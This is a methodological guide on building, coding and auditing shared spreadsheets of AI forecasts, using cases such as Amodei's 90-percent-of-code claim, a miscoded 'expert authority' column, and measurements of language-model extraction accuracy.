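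When an expert gives a word such as "likely" instead of a number, it is safest to copy the word into its own column and leave the percentage blank. Someone who needs numbers for an analysis can name a published scale that converts such words to percentage ranges, then run the analysis twice, once with the bottom of each range and once with the top.

### What the forecaster means by AGI

Dates and probabilities can be coded perfectly well and still belong to different events. These five forecasts from jessicata's list are all about "AGI":

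| Forecaster | Definition in the quotation | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Victor Taelin | Proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as Taelin does | end of 2025 |
| David Patterson | "AI capable of doing all jobs" | end of 2026 |
| Andrew Critch | Replaces a human, for less money, in most jobs, weighted by power | end of 2028, at 75% |
| Demis Hassabis | Invents its own scientific hypotheses, on the level of relativity | 2028 to 2030 |
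| Sam Altman | None | by 20 January 2029 |

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. An AI could meet Taelin's criterion and still be unable to do a nurse's job, so his forecast and Patterson's could correctly get opposite verdicts in the same year. An average of the five dates wouldn't be a forecast of any one event. Taylor remarks that "AGI" is becoming a less useful term, which makes it more important for forecasters to spell out what they mean.

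Some forecasts mention AGI but predict something other than its arrival. For example, the journalist Kevin Roose predicted that one or more companies would soon *claim* to have created AGI. A company's announcement would fulfil that prediction, whatever its system can do.

A long definition is easy to misread if a compiler shortens it. Anthropic expects "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. A reader of Taylor's list complained that this sounds like a forecast of Nobel-level discoveries, but pointed out that the same passage describes tasks that take hours, days or even weeks, while discoveries of that kind take years. If the definition column contained only the part about Nobel Prize winners, many users would think Anthropic was forecasting such discoveries.

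Survey results can depend heavily on the definition used. A 2016 survey asked AI researchers about human-level AI in two ways. According to AI Impacts, the median date was at least 2056 for questions like those in earlier surveys and at least 2106 for questions about the automation of particular occupations. The gap was wider in the 2023 edition. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Metaculus is not an aggregator of expert predictions*, the date for a 50% chance of "full automation of labour" was 2116, 69 years after the date for "high-level machine intelligence". The commenter thinks nobody should cite the survey without mentioning this gap.

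The choice between a minPY and a "median" looks minor next to differences of 50 and 69 years. Part of the gap may come from how the questions were framed, since people seem to think differently about a list of jobs than about an abstract machine. This is another reason to record the wording, which summaries often omit. AI Impacts (2015) says its overview chart collapses "a few slightly different definitions" into one.

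The definition therefore needs its own column, in the forecaster's words, or "none given" if the forecaster didn't define the term. Compilers shouldn't supply their own definition. If the forecaster has defined the term elsewhere, the row can link to that source and give its date, because definitions change too. A second column can sort the rows into broad groups for filtering, such as "all jobs", "remote work" and "AI research". The compiler assigns these groups, and anyone who disagrees can check the forecaster's original words.

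### Amodei and 90 percent of the code

A forecast can use only simple terms and still leave them undefined. In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei forecast that AI would soon write 90 percent of the code. People have argued ever since about whether it came true.

The transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) gives the date and exact wording. On 10 March 2025, Amodei told a live audience, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", referring to a world in which AI writes 90 percent of the code. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. Taylor's version of the first quotation omits "I think".

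The first forecast therefore has an earliest target date of 10 June 2025 and a latest of 10 September 2025. The second needs its own row, with a target date of 10 March 2026 and "may" recorded as a possibility. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written in October 2025, notes that people often misread the second forecast as something Amodei expected.

Amodei gave no probability for either. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests a median of about 4.5 months, the midpoint that Armstrong's rule would give, and from this infers a probability of around 65% within six months. This is a fair way to estimate how wrong Amodei was, but the 65% is Redwood's figure, not his. A few minutes earlier in the transcript, Amodei said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners would arrive in two to four years. Someone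 searching the transcript carelessly could attach that percentage to the wrong forecast.

The phrase "the code" is the hardest part of Amodei's statement to categorize, because he didn't say whose code he meant or whether a script that someone runs once and deletes should count. In this table, "merged code" means code that developers have accepted into a shared codebase.

| Reading | Best available figures | Verdict on 10 September 2025 |
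|---|---|---|
| All new code, everywhere | 29% of Python functions in the US at the end of 2024; a rough estimate of 40% for all code in September 2025 | False |
| Code that reaches production, everywhere | A rough estimate of 20–25% in September 2025 | False |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025 | False |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Probably nearer 90% than 50% in October 2025 | Unclear |
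| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% in October 2025 | Possibly true |

The two rough estimates come from The Information's *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out*. Its reporters put the question to Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, which graded the forecast "F" and cited industry surveys. A chatbot's summary of surveys is poor evidence. The article also says more than six months had passed, but it describes a court ruling of 2 September as that week's news, so the forecast still had a few days to run.

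The 29% is a measurement from *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 developers. The study, published in *Science* in February 2026, says AI "currently" writes this share, so a compiler could easily take it for a 2026 figure. But Complexity Science Hub, the institute that led the research, dates it to the end of 2024, before Amodei made the forecast. The figure also covers only one programming language in one country, so it can't settle by itself whether the forecast came true. Still, the share would have had to triple in a little over eight months for the forecast to come true.

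Taylor judged Amodei's claim "False in the relevant sense". Taylor objected to counting every line because anyone can write a script that produces a huge number of them. Merged code at particular big technology companies seemed a better measure to Taylor, who expected AI's share of it to be under 90% at the time. A reader replied that the number of lines is a fairly natural measure of how much code there is, and that Amodei may well have meant it. Both Taylor and the reader thought Amodei was probably wrong.

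Redwood Research's 50% figure for Anthropic's own code is an informed estimate, based partly on private conversations with employees. Redwood calls applying the statement to Anthropic's code the charitable reading. The reader of Taylor's list was less sure, because AI might write a larger share of the code at firms that do routine work than at a company building something new.

Anthropic's later figures depend heavily on what people count. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, the head of the company's coding tool, as saying that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% as of May 2026. Someone who entered both numbers in one column would see a fall of up to 20 points in four months, but the likelier explanation is a stricter measure. A footnote says the company's leaders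 had been including scripts and experimental code in their public estimates of 90% or more. The 80% is a cautious minimum because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote, so it doesn't show when, or whether, Claude's share of merged code passed 90%.

Amodei's account has also changed. In October 2025 he said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he answered "on many teams", though not uniformly. In February 2026, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he recalled forecasting 90% of "the lines of code" "eight or nine months ago", and said it had happened "at least at some places". He had actually made the forecast eleven months earlier, and his original sentence doesn't mention lines.

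In the same interview he complained that people had taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. The March 2025 transcript supports him. The question was about jobs, but he went on to say that programmers would still have to specify the design and decide how the code should fit together. He told Patel that AI writing 90% of the code, AI doing 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, and a 90% drop in demand for engineers are very different milestones. A spreadsheet needs a separate definition for each, and a forecast of one should never count as a forecast of another.

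As with Hinton, the later explanations belong in the notes. The coded reading should come from what Amodei said in March 2025, because a forecaster who can choose the reading after seeing the results can make almost any forecast look correct. His answer didn't limit the forecast to Anthropic. He described a world in which AI writes the code, as part of a reply about employment in general, so the most natural reading is code across the industry. On that reading, the forecast was false. The scope column should still say "not stated".

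## Setting up the shared sheet and correcting it

A column like "scope" is useful only if everyone who uses the sheet knows what it records. Armstrong and Sotala misread a column in the MIRI dataset, and the mistake produced one of the main findings of their 2012 paper, that experts and non-experts make similar predictions. By their count, 34% of 62 expert predictions and 39% of 33 non-expert predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The graphs for the two groups were almost identical, and Armstrong and Sotala saw "no indication that experts brought any added value".

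In May 2016 Grace pointed out that Armstrong and Sotala's public file had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, with eight possible answers: outside view, causal model, noncausal model, philosophical argument, expert authority, non-expert authority, restatement and unclear. "Expert authority" applied to 62 of the 95 predictions and not to the other 33, the same numbers the paper gives for experts and non-experts. Sotala thought that he and Armstrong must have taken the label to mean that the forecaster was an expert, and both agree that the finding rests on an error.

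Grace had to infer the meaning of "expert authority" from comments in the file. It seemed to cover experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition, and also non-experts who relied on what experts thought. An expert who used a model therefore counted as a non-expert. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter counted as non-experts, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an expert. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec counted as both, because the file had several predictions by each of them and they had not always argued in the same way. Grace found only about ten entries obviously in the wrong group, so the label overlapped with expertise, but too loosely to support a conclusion about experts.

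Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions into AI Impacts' four groups. AGI researchers put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, futurists in 47%, other AI researchers in 27% and everyone else in 13%. The groups differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". Part of the original analysis held up, since he still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except the last.

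The error lasted four years, and Grace could find it only because Armstrong had made the file public and AI Impacts was using it for other work. When a reader asked how she had noticed it, Grace couldn't remember exactly, but guessed that she had wanted to repeat the comparison without the entries AI Impacts had deleted and couldn't find the column. A short codebook entry would probably have prevented the mistake: "Expert authority: the forecaster gives no reason except expert judgement, their own or someone else's. This does not show whether the forecaster is an expert."

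### A template and its codebook

The template below has three linked sheets, for people, sources and forecasts. The sample is Dario Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90 percent of the code, filled in as if a compiler had added it on 5 December 2026. The people sheet has one row for each forecaster:

| Column | Codebook line | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| person_id | P and four digits; never changes | P0031 |
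| name | Full name, or a group's official name | Dario Amodei |
| other_names | Usernames and other spellings | none |
| kind | person, organisation, community or model | person |

The sources sheet has one row for each document or recording:

| Column | Codebook line | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| source_id | D and four digits; never changes | D0112 |
| title | Title and author or publisher, as text | CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Council on Foreign Relations |
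| source_type | recording, own text, transcript, first-hand report, secondary report, dataset or repost | transcript |
| publication_date | Day the source appeared, or "unknown" | unknown |
| link | Address of the original | address of the transcript |
| archive_link | Address of a stored copy that someone has opened | address of the copy |
| last_checked | Day someone last opened the original | 2026-12-05 |

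The forecasts sheet has one row for each entry:

| Column | Codebook line | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| entry_id | F and five digits; never changes, never used again | F00418 |
| statement_id | Shared by all entries from one statement | T00207 |
| person_id | The forecaster's number in the people sheet | P0031 |
| role | Job and employer on the statement date | chief executive, Anthropic |
| reporter | Anyone who relayed the words, or "none" | none |
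| source_id | The source's number in the sources sheet | D0112 |
| location | Page, timestamp or question | answer about jobs |
| quotation | Exact words, with cuts marked | "I think we'll be there in three to six months" |
| setting | paper, post, interview, talk or conversation | interview |
| statement_type | forecast, joke, hope, plan or unclear | forecast |
| statement_date | Day the forecaster said or wrote it | 2025-03-10 |
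| date_precision | day, month, year or approximate | day |
| event | What should happen, in the forecaster's terms | AI writes 90 percent of the code |
| event_group | Compiler's category, from the list | coding |
| definition | Forecaster's definition, or "none given" | none given |
| scope | Whom or what the forecast covers, or "not stated" | not stated |
| condition | Anything that must happen first, or "none" | none |
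| target_earliest | First day the forecast allows; blank if none | 2025-06-10 |
| target_latest | Last day the forecast allows; blank if none | 2025-09-10 |
| maxIY | Latest year implied to be too early; blank if none | 2025 |
| minPY | Earliest year implied to be late enough; blank if none | 2025 |
| probability | Forecaster's own percentage; blank if none | |
| probability_word | Forecaster's own hedge, or "none" | I think |
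| in_frame | yes if a planned search found it, otherwise no | no |
| added | Day the compiler created the row | 2026-12-05 |
| coded_by | Initials of whoever filled in the coded columns | AB |
| status | active, disputed or deleted | active |
| notes | Anything else, such as later explanations | Second forecast in the same answer has its own row |

Columns for the outcome go after these. A small project could drop several columns, but entry_id, quotation, statement_date and source_id are hard to reconstruct later.

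Sorting the sheet changes a forecast's row number but not its identifier. If an article cites "row 14" and someone later inserts a row above it, the citation will point to a different forecast. An identifier based on the forecaster's name is also unreliable, because the name may turn out to be wrong, as with Darrach and Minsky.

Retyping a name in every row also creates variants. An early copy of jessicata's 2025 list has both "Miles Brundage" and "Milus Brundage", and both "Victor Taelin" and "Vector Taelin", so a formula would count four people instead of two. A copy of Aird's database dated 20 May 2020 enters the 2008 Oxford survey under both "GCR Conference" and "Global Catastrophic Risk Conference". It also misspells the surname of the researcher Buck Shlegeris, so searching the name column for the correct spelling finds nothing. With a separate people sheet, the compiler types each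 name once. Giving each person a number would also have helped with the MIRI file, since a quick count would have shown Kurzweil's number in both groups that Armstrong and Sotala compared.

*Largest open collection quotes about AI*, the 800-expert table, has a main version in date order, which scatters each person's quotations, and a second version grouped by name. Every correction has to be made in both. If each forecast has its own row, readers can sort or filter a single sheet by date or name. In Aird's copy, headings such as "AI" and "Biorisk" have their own rows, so sorting the sheet by name would separate them from the estimates below them. The event_group column avoids this.

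### Closed lists, blanks and formulas

A closed list allows only the values in the codebook, which contributors pick from a menu in the cell. Without one, "interview", "Interview" and "podcast interview" become three categories. The list should also cover awkward cases. Aird's copy has a useful column headed "Have I properly read the source myself?", which separates the estimates he had checked from those he had taken from Beard and colleagues' appendix. Most answers are "Yes" or "No", but two are "Sort-of", and filtering for either main answer leaves those rows out. The codebook could add "partly" and define it, for example as having read the passage but not the whole source.

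A blank cell can mean that there was nothing to enter or that nobody has looked yet. In text columns, entering "none given" or "unknown" can avoid the ambiguity. Cells in number columns are better left blank, because text in them can break formulas. In this template, if coded_by contains initials, a blank probability means that the forecaster gave none. Otherwise, the row still needs coding.

Text in a column of numbers can cause a calculation to leave out estimates, as it does in Aird's copy. The sheet converts estimates of total risk into a risk per century, using a column for the number of years each estimate covers. Four of the twelve rows have a question mark in that column, and the conversion shows the error #VALUE! in three of them and is blank in the fourth. The mean at the bottom, 18.2%, covers only the other eight rows. It leaves out Bostrom's estimate, "probably at or above 25%",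 and has no note about the missing rows. Calculations are safer in a separate copy of the data, with the number of rows included next to every result.

The coded_by column matters because readers easily mistake a compiler's judgement for the forecaster's. The website *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?* puts the label "Editors Estimate" on values that its editors inferred, such as "Very unlikely" for Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The quotation beside it is from a speech in which she warned against underestimating "the very real threats" of AI and then read out a public statement on the risk of extinction. "Very unlikely" is an odd reading of those remarks. The label and the quotation let readers see that the reading is the editors' own and reject it.

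### Dates that the spreadsheet changes

Americans write Amodei's statement date as 03/10/2025. A contributor in Europe would read that as 3 October, and the forecast would then seem to run until April 2026. The form 2025-03-10 has only one common reading, and it sorts chronologically even as plain text.

If a contributor types a date without a year, the spreadsheet program adds the current year. Library Carpentry's *Using spreadsheet programs for data organization* gives an example in which every date should have been in 2015, but two became 2017, the year someone typed them in. If a compiler enters "10 March" in December 2026 for a forecast Amodei made in 2025, the forecast will look a year newer than it is.

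Forecasts given as ranges are a particular problem. If a contributor types the "5-10" from Kokotajlo's forecast into an ordinary cell, Excel turns it into 10 May or 5 October, depending on the computer's regional settings. Excel can also make approximate dates look exact. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) dates an earlier set of forecasts to "mid-January". A careful compiler might enter this as "2026-01", which Excel converts to 1 January 2026. The date_precision column at least shows users that the day is unreliable.

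Excel stores dates as numbers. *Data Organization* (Bruna, 2024) explains that it counts days from the end of 1899, so 2 July 2014 is 41822. Some older Mac files count from 1904, so a date copied between the two systems as a bare number shifts by about four years. The simplest protection is to format the date columns as plain text before typing anything, because changing the format afterwards turns existing dates into numbers like 41822.

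### Who may change the sheet

Open editing is easiest for contributors, because anyone with the link can add a forecast or fix a date in seconds, and no queue builds up. But somebody later has to find the duplicates and the values that don't fit the codebook. Some accidents are hard to spot because each row still looks normal. For example, if a visitor sorts only the name column, quotations end up beside the wrong names. Version history can restore the sheet, but somebody then has to re-enter anything added since the accident. Open editing suits a few people who know one another and have read the codebook, and even they should lock the identifiers and quotations.

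Aird chose to have readers suggest entries in comments rather than add them directly, although CSER describes his database as one that "anyone can add to". He reviews the suggestions and copies the ones he accepts into the database by hand, which keeps one standard throughout. In the discussion under MichaelA's post, Pablo Stafforini suggested a combined forecast by LessWrong users, with a median date of January 2047 for human-level AGI. Aird left it out because the database covers the probability of catastrophes, not the arrival of AGI. In an open sheet, someone might well have entered 2047 in a column of percentages. Aird then wrote to AI Impacts to ask whether it would let readers suggest additions to its own dataset of dates.

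The drawback is that one person has to do all the work, including handling suggestions that lead nowhere. In December 2022 a reader recommended two books by Willard Wells, whose methods the reader thought were better than any they had checked in the table. The database had included an estimate from one of those books since at least May 2020. The comment has no reply in the thread.

Metaculus asks contributors to do more of the work. They can report a new prediction from the page of a public figure the site already tracks, or propose a new figure by supplying the five required items. Moderators then don't have to find the quotation, date and link themselves. But people who have only some of the details may give up, and a good submission about someone new has to wait for two more submissions about that person before the site creates a page. Contributors may also fill in a field incorrectly,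 for example by entering the news article's date as the "prediction date".

Software can also help. *AI 2027 tracker* (2026) follows 53 predictions from the *AI 2027* scenario and keeps an update history on each prediction's page. Its maintainer has AI agents gather evidence and draft updates, at first monthly and now weekly. This saves searching, but the maintainer approves every change of status by hand, so each extra draft needs a human decision. A commenter on jessicata's list suggested a script to collect all the casual predictions of about a hundred AI influencers, which would produce far more rows than one volunteer could read.

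For most projects, it probably works best to have a short form that feeds a separate sheet of suggestions, and at least two people who can move rows into the main sheet. Contributors can then see what others have already suggested, and new rows still reach the main sheet when one person is away.

### Corrections, logs and versions

Grace publicly reported the "expert authority" error before anyone had redone the analysis. She had delayed in the hope of doing it properly, then decided it was more important to stop people relying on the finding. A compiler can handle a single entry in the same order, marking it "disputed" as soon as a credible objection arrives and investigating afterwards.

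An entry that fails the investigation should move to a sheet of deleted entries, as in AI Impacts' version of the MIRI data. It should keep its identifier, and the reason for deletion should be a required field. It also helps to record numbers that were deliberately left out. Aird's copy has a line explaining that he left out a number from the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, because its authors had not meant it as an estimate. The next person who finds the number then doesn't need to suggest it.

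A change log records corrections to entries that stay in the sheet. Each line has the date, the entry_id, the column, the old value, the new value, the reason and the editor's initials. Correcting Taylor's premature verdict on the small-language-model forecast by Testingthewaters would take two lines, one changing the outcome from "False" to blank and the other changing the latest target date to 2026-02-01. Both would give the forecaster's objection as the reason. The program's version history can't replace this log because it shows what changed but rarely why, and it may be lost when someone copies the file.

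People who analyse the data need a version that doesn't change. AI Impacts (2015) warns that its current file may not match the results on its page, which was last revised on 10 December 2020. Suppose a user recalculates the median minPY and gets 2039 instead of the published 2037. The user may have made a mistake, or AI Impacts may have added predictions, and the user can't easily tell which without a copy of the file behind the original figure.

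The remedy is to save a frozen copy whenever someone publishes a result, with the date in the file name, and to cite that copy. A plain text format such as CSV, which separates columns with commas, opens in almost any program. It drops colours, comments and menus, so nothing important should be recorded only in those. Yearly lists like Taylor's are almost frozen, but Taylor corrects them after publication, so two people who cite the 2025 list may have read different entries under 2035.

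### When the curator stops

The front page of Aird's database has a "last updated" date of 1 May 2023, more than three and a half years ago. Above that date, he still promises to check readers' comments regularly. CSER still recommends the database and describes him as its reviewer and curator.

*Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, Aird's slides for a talk about his later database of nuclear risks, lists as a common problem that collections "miss many things & aren't updated". Aird proposes combining a fixed paper or post with a living resource to which many people suggest additions, and asks whether there is an easy way to automate updates.

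In December 2021 he had offered to help anyone who would make a better copy of the original database. He would share his nuclear database as a model, review the result, credit its maker and point his own links to it. He might also pay if the work was very good and didn't take much of his time. A shorter version of the appeal is still on the front page, and the links still lead to the old sheet.

Users can still look up older estimates, such as Toby Ord's or those from the 2008 survey. But Aird set out to collect every estimate he could find, and a reader who assumes the database is complete will miss everything since the last update. That gap includes the years when the risk of extinction from AI became a common subject for politicians and company heads. A chart of the entries by year would show a sharp fall after 2023, but only because one person stopped work on the database.

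The date at least lets readers see this. A compiler can do more by giving a second person full editing rights from the start, allowing anyone to copy the data, and writing a codebook clear enough for a stranger to continue the coding. If nobody takes over, the compiler's last job is to save a frozen version and replace the invitation to comment with a notice that updates have ended. Dividing the work into yearly lists also helps, because a finished year remains a complete record even if the next list never appears.

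Readers also need to be able to find an improved version of a spreadsheet. A commenter on *Largest open collection quotes about AI* gave the address of one and asked the compiler to link to it from the post. Anyone who reads only the post will miss the address in the comment.

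## Checking entries with second readers, samples and language models

Readers caught the wrong date on the Forethought entry and the early verdict on Testingthewaters because they happened to know those forecasts. Most rows have no such reader, so the number of complaints is a poor guide to how many rows are wrong. A compiler can get a better estimate by asking a second person to code some of the same statements and by checking a random sample of rows against their sources.

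### Two people code the same statements

Some columns depend on judgement, such as whether a remark is a forecast or a joke. Two people should fill these in separately, from the same quotations and codebook, without seeing each other's answers. The share of answers on which they agree is easy to calculate, but it flatters the codebook, because two people answering at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

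kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 statements is a forecast:

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| First coder: no | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 80 of the 100 statements, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder says yes 70% of the time. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the statements and no to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which makes chance agreement 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means the coders reached roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

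Kappa is misleading when nearly every answer is the same. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) had two people check 303 items that a language model had labelled as sentences quoting prediction-market odds. One person rejected four items and the other rejected seven different ones, so they agreed on 292, or 96.4%. But two people who say yes that often would agree on about 96.4% by chance, so kappa was roughly zero. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore also reported Gwet's AC1, which is more reliable when answers are lopsided. It was 0.962.

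A forecast sheet has the same problem in its statement_type column, because nearly every row on the main sheet is a forecast. The compiler can add some statements that were left off the sheet, so that the coders have something to reject, and publish the four counts as well as kappa. Kappa is unsuitable for target years because it treats a one-year difference the same as a difference of a century. It is more useful to report how often the coders entered the same year and how far apart their answers typically were when they differed.

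The compiler should calculate agreement before the coders discuss anything, then go through the disagreements one at a time. Some will be slips, where one coder overlooked a word, and only need correcting. Others will expose a gap in the codebook, such as whether rhetorical questions count as forecasts. The compiler should then write a rule and recode every row it affects, including rows on which the coders agreed.

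*Decoding Market Emotions in Cryptocurrency Tweets via Predictive Statement Classification* (2026), which sorts 3,116 tweets into predictions and other statements, has some rules of this kind. Its annotators skipped questions such as "Will Bitcoin rise?" unless the writer clearly implied an answer, and ignored sarcastic predictions unless they explicitly mentioned a future outcome. If a tweet had several predictions, they labelled only the dominant one. This last rule works for classifying tweets, but in a forecast sheet it would leave out half of David Krueger's statement about "the real AI" and human extinction.

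Some statements will stay ambiguous however long the coders discuss them. It's more honest to enter "unclear" for these and put both readings in the notes than to have a third person break the tie, which would make the cell look as certain as the rest. If the codebook has changed, the coders need new statements to measure agreement again, because they will remember their decisions on the old ones.

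### Reopening the sources of 100 rows

Two coders can agree perfectly about a quotation that the forecaster never said, so somebody has to check the sources to catch such errors. The compiler picks 100 entry_ids with a random number generator, and someone other than the person named in coded_by opens each original. It helps if the checker writes down the speaker, date and meaning before looking at the sheet's version, since people tend to accept an answer already in front of them.

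Suppose five of the 100 rows are wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is 5%, but another 100 rows might easily have contained two errors or nine. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate, where p is the share of errors in the sample, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.05 and n = 100, the Wilson interval runs from 2.2% to 11.2%. In a sheet of 2,000 rows, that is about 40 to 220 rows with errors. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give 0.7% to 9.3%. It fails when the checker finds no errors, because its interval is then zero, while Wilson's still allows an error rate of up to 3.7%. Larger samples narrow the interval slowly. Checking four times as many rows and finding 20 errors in 400 gives a range of 3.3% to 7.6%.

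The result also depends on who does the checking. In *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), two students checked a language model's output on the same 198 segments of financial analysts' reports. One passed 157 of them (79%) and the other passed 182 (92%). The paper's own accuracy figure is 73%, or 145 segments, which appears to be the number that both students passed. If so, they failed 41 and 16 segments but had only four failures in common, when chance alone would have produced about three, so they hardly agreed on which segments were wrong. A compiler should therefore define an error in writing before checking starts, and have two people check at least some of the same rows.

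A single error rate hides what kind of errors they are, and different errors damage different uses of the data:

| Error | Example | What it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Muehlhauser's altered wording of the *Life* passage | Any later attempt to code the statement again |
| Speaker | Minsky's alleged forecast under Darrach's name | Comparisons between people |
| Date | Forethought's decade of progress under 2035 | Horizons, and when anyone can judge the forecast |
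| Coding | "Expert authority" read as "expert" | Averages and comparisons between groups |

Errors should be counted by type, because each type affects different uses of the sheet. Five small slips in quotations wouldn't affect a median calculated from the target years, but five wrong names would make the sheet unfit for ranking forecasters. The error rate for each type should be calculated only from rows that could contain that error. If 20 of the 100 sampled rows give a probability and three of those probabilities are wrong, the error rate is 15%, even though only 3% of the sampled rows are affected. With only 20 rows, the 95% confidence interval is very wide, from 5% to 36%.

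Coding errors are easy to miss when the wording looks right. A Reddit user's list of failed predictions by Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, included a forecast that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. The programmer Dan Luu checked the original for *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026) and found that Zitron had forecast either a collapse or a large new round of fundraising. OpenAI raised the money, but Luu left the forecast out, reasoning that a company whose costs exceed its revenue has to do one or the other.

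### How much language models find, and how much of it is right

An audit of existing rows can't reveal forecasts that the compiler missed. Precision and recall are both worth measuring, particularly if a language model does the searching. Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall is the share of items in the source that the search found. No study in 2026 seems to have measured both for AI forecasts, but two studies did so for similar tasks, both using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

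Ibrahim and Zaki studied which prediction-market prices get into the news. A program searched 6,990 articles for suitable wording and found 1,826 candidate sentences, and another step proposed a market for each. A language model was then used to classify whether each sentence quoted market odds and whether the proposed market was the right one. Two human annotators checked 303 items without seeing the model's labels. The first annotator found that 299 of them did quote odds, a precision of 98.7%, and that 205 of the 210 that named a specific market had the right one (97.6%). The second annotator's answers put precision at 97.7% for quoting odds and 96.2% for the choice of market.

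These are excellent figures, but the audit covered only items the model had accepted. As Ibrahim and Zaki acknowledge, the audit couldn't measure how many items the model had wrongly rejected or how many sentences the first search had missed. Their only test of what the search found used 21 hand-picked pairs of articles and markets, which they had also used while building the search. A sheet could have the same 98.7% precision and still lack half of the forecasts in its sources.

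Chausson and Ross (2026) also measured recall in *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale*. They gave the model batches of 30 tweets about the 2020 US election or the 2022 football World Cup and asked it for the main claims, meaning short statements of opinion such as "FIFA is corrupt". Chausson listed the claims in 24 batches by hand for comparison.

| | Election | World Cup |
|---|---|---|
| Claims found by hand | 338 | 209 |
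| Share the model also found, including partial matches | 56% | 63% |
| Share it matched exactly | 29% | 23% |
| Precision | 88% | 87% |

A second annotator repeated the precision judgements on six batches, and agreement with the first judgements had a kappa of 0.75. Kappa was 0.78 for the World Cup and 0.66 for the election, so the annotators did not always agree on what counted as a mistake by the model.

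Most of the errors were extrapolations. For example, the model extracted the claim that FIFA is corrupt from a tweet blaming FIFA "for enabling situations like this". It also took some sarcasm literally and sometimes credited a quotation to the person who had tweeted it. But it never invented a claim outright, since each one was present in at least one tweet in the batch.

The percentages probably don't apply to AI forecasts. A phrase such as "by 2030" is easier to spot than an opinion, but a three-hour podcast is harder to search than 30 tweets. The instructions were also to find the main claims, whereas a compiler would want every forecast. The same types of error are more likely to occur. A model that extrapolates could turn a guest's worry about AI agents into a forecast of disaster. One that misses sarcasm would log Yudkowsky's "Five whole years" under 2030, and one that confuses speakers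 could credit a podcast host with someone else's prediction the host was reading out.

Context may also affect how much a model finds. When Chausson and Ross mixed tweets from different topics and communities in the same batch, recall fell from 56% to 48% for the election and from 63% to 51% for the World Cup, while precision barely changed. This is a reason for compilers to give the model one whole conversation at a time instead of isolated passages from many.

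Low recall is a bigger problem than imperfect precision because nobody sees the missing items. If a model with 88% precision and 60% recall proposes 1,000 rows, a reviewer can find and reject the 120 bad ones, but nearly 590 genuine forecasts never reach the reviewer. The missed forecasts are unlikely to be a random sample. If the model mostly misses hedged or indirect forecasts, the forecasters in the sheet will look bolder than they were.

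One small test used actual forecasts. Arb Research had spent about eight person-weeks assessing the predictions of three science-fiction writers, and in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tried to have a language model do part of this work. Arb's readers had found 14 predictions in a newspaper article by Isaac Asimov. OpenAI's o1 listed 15, which covered ten of Arb's 14. Some of the 15 repeated the same prediction in different forms, so the similar totals did not mean that the lists matched. Ten out of 14 is 71%, but the Wilson interval runs from 45% to 88%.

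Two of the four missing predictions concerned fertility, and Spicer suspects the model skipped them because the instructions asked only for predictions about technology. The other two were about space, and the model may have merged them with similar ones. Repeated runs on the same article produced 12 to 17 predictions with o1 and 6 to 17 with the older GPT-4o. Both models are long out of date, but running an extraction several times is still an easy way to see how stable it is, and pooling the results should catch some of what a single run misses. Spicer left open whether the method would work on texts where the predictions are only implied.

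### Trackers that disclose machine help

AI Prophecy Index labels every assessment "AI-assisted editorial assessment. Check the linked source before relying on it." The warning is useful, but the site paraphrases the predictions, which makes them harder to check because readers can't search the source for the site's wording. For example, its entry for Ajeya Cotra's forecast of 100-hour software tasks combines the forecast with her reason for revising it and a benchmark result.

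The assessments need checking as well. One concerns a forecast that AI will solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The assessment treats this as harder than what AI achieved in 2025, when the task was supposedly "all six problems rather than just the hardest". Solving all six includes solving the hardest, so the comparison makes no sense, but a quick reader could miss the error because the sentence is fluent.

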